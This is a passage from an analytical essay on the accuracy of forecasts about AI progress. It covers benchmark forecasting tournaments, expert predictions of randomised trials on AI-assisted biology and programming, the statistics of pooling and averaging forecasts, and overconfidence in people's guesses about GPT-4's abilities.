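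By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Record reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Record reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
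| Record reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the benchmark figures are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a forecast centred on the right value would give 50%. On that reading, the experts were close to 50% on QuALITY and well below it on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters' figures were lower than the experts' on every question.

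Some of the gap may have come from what each group had read. Early in the tournament, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Apparently, many of them hadn't yet taken Minerva into account, while the experts had. After the groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters raised their forecasts but stayed below the experts.

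Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

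That comparison with simple rules doesn't apply directly to AI benchmarks. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The Institute's results don't show how well trend extrapolation did on the AI questions alone.

### Barely better than chance

A larger set of AI questions gives a less flattering picture of crowd forecasts. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's forecast for each one at the time the question closed, using a logarithmic score. In its simplest form this is

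$$\log\frac{f(y)}{u(y)}$$

where *f(y)* is the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value *y*, and *u(y)* is the density of a flat forecast that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. A score of zero means that the crowd did no better than the flat forecast, and higher is better.

The forecasts' average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about numbers. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the question's range. Prieto concludes that the crowd narrowly beat chance and did worse than usual, despite the prizes, and suggests that the questions may have been harder or that forecasters may have worked on them less carefully. Chance is a somewhat harder baseline than it sounds, because whoever writes the question picks its range. If the range runs from 40% to 60%, even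 a flat forecast places the result within a fairly narrow band.

Forecasts weren't detectably worse for questions with longer horizons, and questions with more forecasters weren't answered more accurately. Prieto also compared these results with an earlier, smaller Metaculus series on AI, whose forecasters were a mix of the site's top performers and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 on numerical questions. The gap is consistent with expertise having helped but doesn't prove it, because the questions differed.

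Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. But when Prieto separated the questions by type, the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out in the total.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate, at least on average. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people to predict the record benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers.

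Most respondents found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. Seventy-three per cent claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The respondents were fairly junior and unusually confident about fast progress, so their results may not represent machine-learning researchers in general.

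The "record before" in the table includes the results that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Record before | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high |
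| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecasts were off by 10.1 points on average, a good result for a year in which two of the records more than doubled. Forecasting no change after o3 would have given an average error of about 30 points, so the group's skill score against that baseline was about 0.67.

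The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. A few dozen people explained their forecasts, and two reasons for the low ones stood out. Some people had judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. The second mistake was about what companies would publish rather than what models could do, but it also made forecasts too low.

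On SWE-Bench Verified, by contrast, respondents forecast too high a score. They expected companies to keep tuning their models for it, since Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a new model, and they expected the score to climb quickly to a ceiling of around 90%. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the ceiling may have been lower. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast was for one system to solve slightly more than all of those models combined.

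The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40%. The baseline was also a problem, because o3's 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured at most 18.7% for the same model.

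Other results depended on how the organisers settled the question. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven tasks, and it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested two newer models that might have scored higher. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3%, which would have halved the error. OSWorld's makers also change its tasks over time, and a major update in July 2025 altered most of them, so a forecaster may miss by six points because the test changed after the forecast.

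Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts, but they were not significantly more or less accurate than the rest. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 forecasters. They did worst on questions where their forecasts were too high, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on Cybench.

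The survey's respondents did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They expected the yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for a model in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in biological and similar weapons. All three happened, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from.

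### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again and closed it on 25 January 2026, but the questions are about the end of the year, so the forecasts cannot be given final scores yet. Two other sets of forecasts for 2026 can be checked early, and both look too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May. Participants predicted a "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

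On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount that experts expected by December. It was then 18 minutes below their median forecast with almost eight months left, so that forecast is very likely to end up too low.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within two months, Cotra called the software engineering forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In August, Cotra reviewed ten predictions about particular feats, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, Cotra had given an easier task about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one about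 20%.

By 13 August AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game at roughly a child's pace and solved every problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra counted a third easy task, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game, as probably achieved. She thought the harder mathematics task, writing a paper fit for a top journal, was "beaten in spirit". AI systems had not yet planned a wedding or written a long, high-quality text game, and the remaining cases were open or unmet. Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast.

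The count alone is weaker evidence for that. Five tasks with an 80% chance and five with a 20% chance give five expected successes by 31 December. With 60% of the period gone, a steady pace would have produced three, and Cotra counted about four. Cotra points out that tasks chosen for being easy to specify tend to be easier for AI systems. These forecasts were not of benchmark scores, and AI models helped judge several of the results. Still, a forecaster who ranked near the top in 2025 was too cautious in at least two areas a year later.

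Several benchmarks in these contests no longer work as they did when the forecasters made their predictions. Models had nearly saturated MATH by the start of 2025, and the best score on RE-Bench had passed the human expert's level by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update to FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of its problems and left 338 in the full set, so a score on the new version can't be compared with the 40.7% of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks.

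### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too low for MATH and MMLU in 2022, for all four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament, for benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament, and for four of five benchmarks in 2025, though two of those four misses were tiny. Surveys of machine-learning researchers show a similar pattern for language. Planned Obsolescence reports that in 2016 these researchers expected too much from AI in games and robotics and too little in language and programming.

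Forecasters sometimes overestimated scores, as they did for the altered images in 2022 and SWE-Bench Verified in 2025. Metaculus users also overestimated scores on QuALITY, where the persuasion tournament's forecasts had been too low. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) gives a final median of 80.6 and a result of 69.7. That question asked for an exam-style score on only the hard questions, so the tournament may have been forecasting a different number. The best reported score also rises only if somebody tests a new model and reports the result, and interest in QuALITY may have faded.

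Treating each benchmark as separate evidence exaggerates the case for a bias in forecasts. A better general model raises scores on MATH, MMLU and most other language benchmarks together, so a forecaster who didn't expect that model is wrong on all of them. The four misses in the persuasion tournament are therefore closer to one surprise than to four. But forecasts have missed in the same direction across several years and several groups, which is harder to explain by a single surprise.

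It is less clear whether accuracy has improved. The table compares median forecasts made up to about a year ahead. The first three rows cover MATH and MMLU, and the last covers the four percentage benchmarks. Skill is measured against a forecast of no change.

| Forecasters | Result due | Average error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | June 2022 | 24.0 | 0.28 |
| Hypermind | June 2023 | 9.7 | 0.49 |
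| Steinhardt | June 2023 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| AI Digest respondents | December 2025 | 10.1 | 0.67 |

Everyone forecast more accurately after 2022, but accuracy hasn't improved steadily since, and the early results for 2026 look worse again. The rows cover different benchmarks and people, and Minerva's large jump dominates the first row. Steinhardt's row contains only two forecasts, both by one person and made after a public embarrassment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, scored separately for each type of forecaster. Repeating the tournaments would show whether experts are learning or had a few good years.

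### Why a trend may be easier than a single run

A benchmark record is the best of many attempts, and the best of many attempts varies less than any one of them. If *n* teams make independent attempts whose scores follow the same distribution *F*, then

$$P(\text{record} \le x) = F(x)^n$$

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the figure from the Greek fine-tuning runs, the best of 20 scores has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Real teams copy one another and differ in skill, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller. Still, someone forecasting the record can ignore most of the runs that go badly, unlike someone forecasting a single run.

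A benchmark record also can't fall, so Steinhardt knew in July 2022 that the record on MATH would be at least 50.3% the following June. But fine-tuning can make a model worse, even at the task it was tuned on, so its score afterward may be lower than its starting score.

One source of progress can also make up for the lack of another, as happened with the 2023 record on MATH, but not within a single run where the data and settings are fixed.

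Extending a trend only helps when a benchmark has enough past results. MMLU had a string of published results by 2022, and extending its trend at the same rate gave an error of under 3 points. Scores on MATH stayed at about 7% until Minerva, so extending the trend in 2021 predicted no progress, and the same method overshot by 15 points after Minerva. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* fitted a formula to the shrinking improvements between successive records in speedrunning, where people race to finish video games, and predicted new records better than a forecast of no improvement. The formula also beat that forecast on machine-learning benchmarks, but their histories were much shorter, and there wasn't enough data to establish that their records follow the formula.

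Someone about to fine-tune a model on a new dataset usually has one starting score and no history, like the 2021 forecasters. A company that has done fifty similar runs is better off because it can use the usual gain from those runs as its trend. Even then, a small choice can matter more than the trend, as the formatting stage in GPT-4's fine-tuning probably did.

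## How far apart are experts' forecasts, and what does the spread mean?

The benchmark contests produced group medians, but a company planning a fine-tuning run usually has only one or two people to ask. If experts' predictions differ widely, the answer it gets depends on whom it asks. Two studies recorded such a spread in detail, for predictions of randomised trials in which people worked with or without general-purpose language models. These trials involved no fine-tuning, so they bear on it only by analogy, but the forecasters similarly had to read a description of an experiment and predict a number they couldn't look up.

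### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

The spread among experts' forecasts doesn't measure how unsure each expert is. If two groups of five experts predict the accuracy of the same fine-tuned model, and each expert also gives a 90% interval, one group's predictions can be closer together even though its members give wider intervals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 |
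| Each person's 90% interval | 20 points either way | 3 points either way |
| Interquartile range of the forecasts | 2 points | 20 points |

An organiser can pool a group by giving each expert's distribution equal weight. If expert *i* has the central forecast $m_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$, the variance of the pool is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$$

The sum over $s_i^2$ measures the uncertainty that people state, and the sum over $(m_i - \bar m)^2$ measures their disagreement. If the intervals come from normal distributions, stated uncertainty contributes 148 to group A's variance and disagreement contributes 2, while in group B they contribute 3 and 200. The pooled standard deviations are 12 and 14 points, so the two groups are about equally uncertain overall.

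Group B's intervals don't overlap, so at least four of the five must miss the model's score, whatever it is. The organiser can therefore tell before anyone trains the model that group B's members are overconfident. Group A's members could be well calibrated. But if the organiser had asked only for single numbers, as many studies do, group A would have looked almost certain of the result.

### Seventy-seven forecasts of a laboratory trial

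*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the strongest models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Five people (6.6%) succeeded without the models and four (5.2%) succeeded with them.

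Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages. The table gives the median forecasts reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, along with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when choosing the size of the trial.

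| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had so few successes that it measured each rate only roughly. The 95% intervals run from about 3% to 14% for the internet-only arm and from 2% to 13% for the arm with models. The whole group's median forecast of 12% for the internet-only arm is therefore consistent with the result, but its 27% for the other arm is far too high for chance to explain. The trial is weaker evidence about the relative gain. The group's medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which falls within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial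 after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Much of the spread in forecasts seems to come from disagreement about how many beginners would succeed without help from a model. Virologists' and superforecasters' medians for the internet-only arm were 22 points apart, but the medians for the two arms differed by 10 points among virologists and 8 among superforecasters. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected, since the same subtraction gives 15 points for the whole group.

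The organisers' own assumptions were less accurate than the panel's medians. They had planned for enough participants to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Beginners found growing cells much easier than the organisers had expected, and the other two core tasks much harder.

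### Were the superforecasters really better?

The superforecasters' medians were closest to both results, but the statistical support is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined and found p-values of 0.73 for the internet-only arm and 0.24 for the other. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.065. None of the four differences was significant at the usual 5% level. The tests were t-tests, which compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference between medians. When Parry and colleagues resampled the data many times, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

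Of all 77 people, the 15 most accurate over 12 questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If virologists had been as accurate as everyone else, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance that none made the top 15. This comparison was made after seeing the results, and the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, so it is suggestive at most.

Superforecasters expected less from AI than specialists did, both in this trial and in the 2022 persuasion tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute scored. Their forecasts were too low for mathematics benchmarks but closer than the specialists' for beginners in a laboratory. These two studies can't tell a manager whose forecast of a fine-tuning run to trust, because which group was more accurate depended on whether the result turned out high or low.

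### What happened when forecasters saw the results

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate on the trial also disagreed widely about the risk, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725%.

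Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range between the quartiles narrowed notably.

It is hard to say how much of this narrowing reflects learning, because the forecasters received evidence and other people's opinions together, and no group saw only one of them. A forecaster who had answered 0.005% might have moved only because they learned that the median answer was 60 times higher. The 2028 outcome also can't show which forecasters were right, because a single event is too little evidence to distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance.

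Forecasters were asked to predict a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026, assuming the same number of participants. Their median forecast for the group using models was 7%, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in that group, only one possible result, five successes, lies between those quartiles. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. The middle half of the forecasts spanned just 1.5 points, although chance can easily move the result by 5. The spread among forecasters therefore doesn't show how wide an interval each of them should give.

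### Experienced programmers and a forecast with the wrong sign

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs, each taking about two hours, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each job would take with and without AI tools before a random draw decided whether they could use the tools for it.

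The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR also gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial and asked for a single prediction, paying up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The table shows the change in working time they expected.

| Experts | Most optimistic | Quartile | Median | Quartile | Least optimistic | Mean |
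|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −80% | −56% | −37.5% | −26% | +82% | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −89% | −55.5% | −33% | −20% | 0% | −38% |

The two groups' average forecasts differ by less than a point, but experts within each group disagree widely. The middle half of each group's forecasts covers 30 points or more, so one expert could easily have predicted that the tools would save a fifth of the programmers' time while another in the same field predicted half.

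None of the 54 machine-learning experts expected a slowdown, so the result fell outside the range of their forecasts. The forecasts varied widely in how optimistic they were, but that spread did not indicate that a slowdown was possible. The experts gave no intervals, so we can't tell whether they would have considered a slowdown possible if asked.

The programmers got the size and even the sign of AI's average effect wrong, but their forecasts were still useful for comparing jobs. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. AI didn't slow them down on jobs where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on jobs where they expected smaller savings.

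The trial covered 16 people working on code they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated change in working time of −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

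METR calls these figures very weak evidence of how much the tools now help. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs for that reason. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and jobs that gained most. TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speedup on jobs where programmers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. That fits the first trial, where programmers' forecasts also helped to rank jobs by AI's effect on how long they took.

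The 24% saving that the programmers predicted in early 2025 lies well inside the interval for the returning group half a year or more later. Like some of the benchmark forecasts, theirs may have been wrong at the time but right for a later date. A company that paid for the tools in February 2025 because of that forecast would still have been misled.

### When an average beats its members

On a single question, at most half of a group can forecast more accurately than the group's median. If the true result is above the median, everyone who forecast the median or less is at least as far off as the median, and they make up at least half the group. The same reasoning applies if the result is below the median. This limit doesn't hold for the mean, which more than half the group can beat.

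How much an average improves on its members depends on the kind of error they make. For any group,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y)^2 = (\bar x - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side splits it into the squared error of the group's average forecast and the members' disagreement, and averaging removes only the disagreement. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for 119 researchers who had predicted 24 effects in an experiment on how people judge men and women who show anger at work. Their average squared error was 0.22, and the squared error of their averaged forecast was 0.02. Disagreement therefore made up about nine-tenths of their average squared error. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.67 for the median individual and 0.87 for the averaged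 forecast.

The averaged forecast kept the errors that the researchers shared. As a group they expected much more bias against women than the experiment found.

If everyone shares a bias *b* and each person also makes an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of an average of *n* people is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If experts share a bias of 5 points and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, one expert's forecast has a root-mean-square error of 11.2 points. Averaging five experts' forecasts reduces this to 6.7, and averaging twenty reduces it to 5.5. The error can't fall below 5 because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few experts.

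DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found about the same. They had 208 academics predict the effects of 15 ways of motivating online workers to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. Nearly 10,000 workers took part, so the results were precise. Across all 15 treatments, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, and averaging only five people's forecasts already brought a large improvement. But on several single treatments, most of the academics beat the average. The average's advantage builds up over many questions because people who are closer on one are usually further off on another. A company can therefore count on this advantage if it forecasts fifty fine-tuning runs a year, but not if it forecasts only one.

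Experts often seem to share a bias when they predict the effect of an intervention. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists expected text-message reminders to raise vaccination rates by 4.5 percentage points, but the actual rise was 2.1. Even the most experienced scientists overestimated the effects of such nudges. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same tendency across 66 projects with known results, although the average forecast still predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Economic forecasts also don't scatter evenly around the truth, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), which tested decades of professional predictions.

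METR's machine-learning experts are an extreme case. All 54 forecasts were on the same side of the result, so their errors didn't cancel when averaged. The group's mean forecast was off by 57 points, the same as the average expert's error. The median forecast was slightly closer, off by 52 points.

The median also avoids a problem with averaging METR's forecasts, which is that the result depends on the scale. METR asked experts how many times as long the work would take without AI. If one expert answers 1 and another 3, the average is 2, which means AI saves 50% of the time. Converting each answer to time saved first gives 0% and 67%, and the average is 33%. With an odd number of experts, the median is the same person's answer on either scale.

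As a group, experts have mostly underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks and overestimated how well people would do when using them. Nobody has measured experts' shared bias in forecasting fine-tuning scores, so there is no known correction to apply to a panel's median. A company could estimate its own staff's bias by recording their forecasts and comparing them with the results.

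### What produces the spread?

Part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools had helped them. Their median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three wordings METR used, and 3 times as fast. METR had designed two of the wordings to get nearly equivalent answers, but they didn't. Two people who interpret the same question differently can therefore disagree even if they believe the same things. Similarly, the Anthropic employees may have had different tests in mind for the company's 30% estimate.

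METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in that survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates downwards. Their lower estimates may therefore reflect a different starting figure rather than a different experience.

Starting figures explain a good deal in the other studies too, including most of the gap between virologists and superforecasters on the laboratory trial. When the forecasters later received the trial's actual result as a common starting figure, the quartiles of their forecasts for a 2026 repeat were only 1.5 points apart, though seeing other people's forecasts probably also narrowed the range. DellaVigna and Pope gave everyone the results of three treatments before asking about the rest. Online workers were still further off than academics on how many points people typically score, but their averaged forecast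 put the treatments, which tested different motives, in nearly the right order. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

Views about AI progress matter more in longer-range forecasts. For a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2030, the quartiles were 8% and 15%, a range almost five times as wide as for 2026. Everyone started from the same 2025 result, so most of the added spread probably reflects different expectations of future models. In the 2025 benchmark survey, people who expected human-level machines soon also forecast higher scores. METR (2025) notes that people disagree significantly even about what existing measurements of AI's research abilities imply.

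Such views should matter least for one fine-tuning run on an existing model, because the result comes within days or weeks. A large spread would more likely mean that some experts don't know the model's score before training, or that some are predicting a typical run and others the best of many. An organiser can easily check both by telling everyone the starting score, stating which run counts, and asking again. It would be better to collect the new answers before showing people one another's, so that any narrowing of the spread comes from the added information.

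### What a decision-maker can do with it

Suppose a company will use the fine-tuned model only if its accuracy is above 75%. In the invented example, all five experts in group A forecast less than 75%, but their intervals are so wide that each still gives the model between a 28% and a 40% chance of passing. In group B, three of the five experts forecast that it will fall short and two that it will pass. The pooled chance of passing is about 34% for group A and 40% for group B, so neither group's forecasts settle whether the model will pass.

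Group B's members can't all be right, so it is worth an hour of their time to find out why they disagree. One of them may have run a similar job before, or they may be picturing different test sets. Talking is unlikely to help group A, whose members already agree and know they are uncertain. A small trial run, such as one on a tenth of the data, would probably be more useful to them than another expert's opinion.

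## Does people's confidence about model abilities match their accuracy?

Group B, whose members were sure of five incompatible answers, is hypothetical, but real people have answered questions about AI in much the same way. Hardly any of the evidence concerns fine-tuning. The Transluce participants were right more often when they felt more confident, but they rated their confidence in words, not probabilities. The other studies cover what general-purpose models can do or will soon do.

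### Thirty questions nobody could check yet

In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked visitors to his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving a 90% confidence interval for each. The questions ranged from whether people could buy a robot to do their laundry to what the leading AI companies would be worth. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reviewed the answers long before anyone could grade them, and could already tell that many were wrong.

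One question asked what share of the other contestants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming competition. According to Carlini, at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. To see how this can happen, suppose that four readers give the ranges 30 to 60, 50 to 80, 75 to 95 and 90 to 99. A result of 55 falls inside two of the ranges, and so does a result of 78 or 92. No result falls inside three. In general, coverage on a question can't exceed the largest share of intervals that overlap at any one point:

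$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y \le u_i\} \;\le\; \max_z \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le z \le u_i\}$$

The right side doesn't contain the result *y*, so anyone can work it out on the day the survey closes.

A low ceiling on one question doesn't prove overconfidence, because many people can be wrong about the same surprising result. But if the ceilings average well below 90% over many questions, the group as a whole can't be calibrated. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all questions.

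On the programming question, even someone with no idea of the answer could have given a range of 0 to 100, which was certain to contain the result. Under the interval score, that range also beats a 20-point range that misses the result by more than 4 points.

The method detects overconfidence only when people disagree. If all the readers had answered "40 to 50", their intervals would have overlapped completely and the ceiling would have been 100%, however unlikely the range. METR's 54 machine-learning experts made a similar shared mistake when none of them expected AI tools to slow programmers down. The true coverage of Carlini's readers can therefore be much lower than the ceiling, and it may well be on the programming question, since Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 model probably already beat more than 90% of contestants.

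The respondents were people who read Carlini's website and chose to answer, with nothing at stake. Some may have taken "90% interval" to mean the range they found most likely, so their narrow intervals may reflect a misunderstanding of the question rather than overconfidence. A company that asks its engineers for intervals would be misled just as badly by the same misunderstanding.

### Guessing what GPT-4 could do

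Forecasts about an existing model can be scored immediately. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players read a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and enter the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The 28 questions include an integral, a Wordle puzzle, a tic-tac-toe position and a request to draw the American flag. They concern GPT-4 as it was at launch in March 2023, so the results are out of date as evidence about the model but still useful as evidence about the players.

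The game scores each answer by its log loss:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if GPT-4 was right} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if GPT-4 was wrong} \end{cases}$$

A perfect log loss is 0, and answering 50% always gives 0.69. As with the Brier score, players get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but confident mistakes are penalized far more heavily. A player who is wrong at 90% confidence scores 2.3, compared with 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

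Carlini publishes the players' average loss on each question. Across the 28 questions, the mean loss is about 1.40, twice the 0.69 a player would have received by answering 50% every time. The average was below 0.69 on only two questions. The last column of the table gives the probability a player would have had to assign to the true outcome to receive the same loss.

| Question | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
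|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.12 | 89% |
| Integration by parts | 0.56 | 57% |
| Drawing the US flag | 0.73 | 48% |
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 1.81 | 16% |
| Best move in tic-tac-toe | 2.22 | 11% |
| "Hello" in ASCII | 2.39 | 9% |

Players could have an average loss of 1.40 and still be right most of the time. Someone who is right four times in five but always says 99.9% loses 1.38 on average. Saying 80% for the same guesses would reduce the loss to 0.50, which is better than the 0.69 from always saying 50%. So players may have known a good deal about GPT-4, and overconfidence alone may have made them score worse than someone who knew nothing.

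Some of the loss has more ordinary causes. Nearly everybody must have expected GPT-4 to know the capital of France, yet the average loss on that question was 0.12. This could be explained if fewer than 2% of players typed a number at the wrong end of the scale. Carlini also seems to have wanted questions that people would misjudge, since the site invites players to submit ones that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses". The same players would probably have done better on a random sample of everyday requests.

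### From one answer to the next

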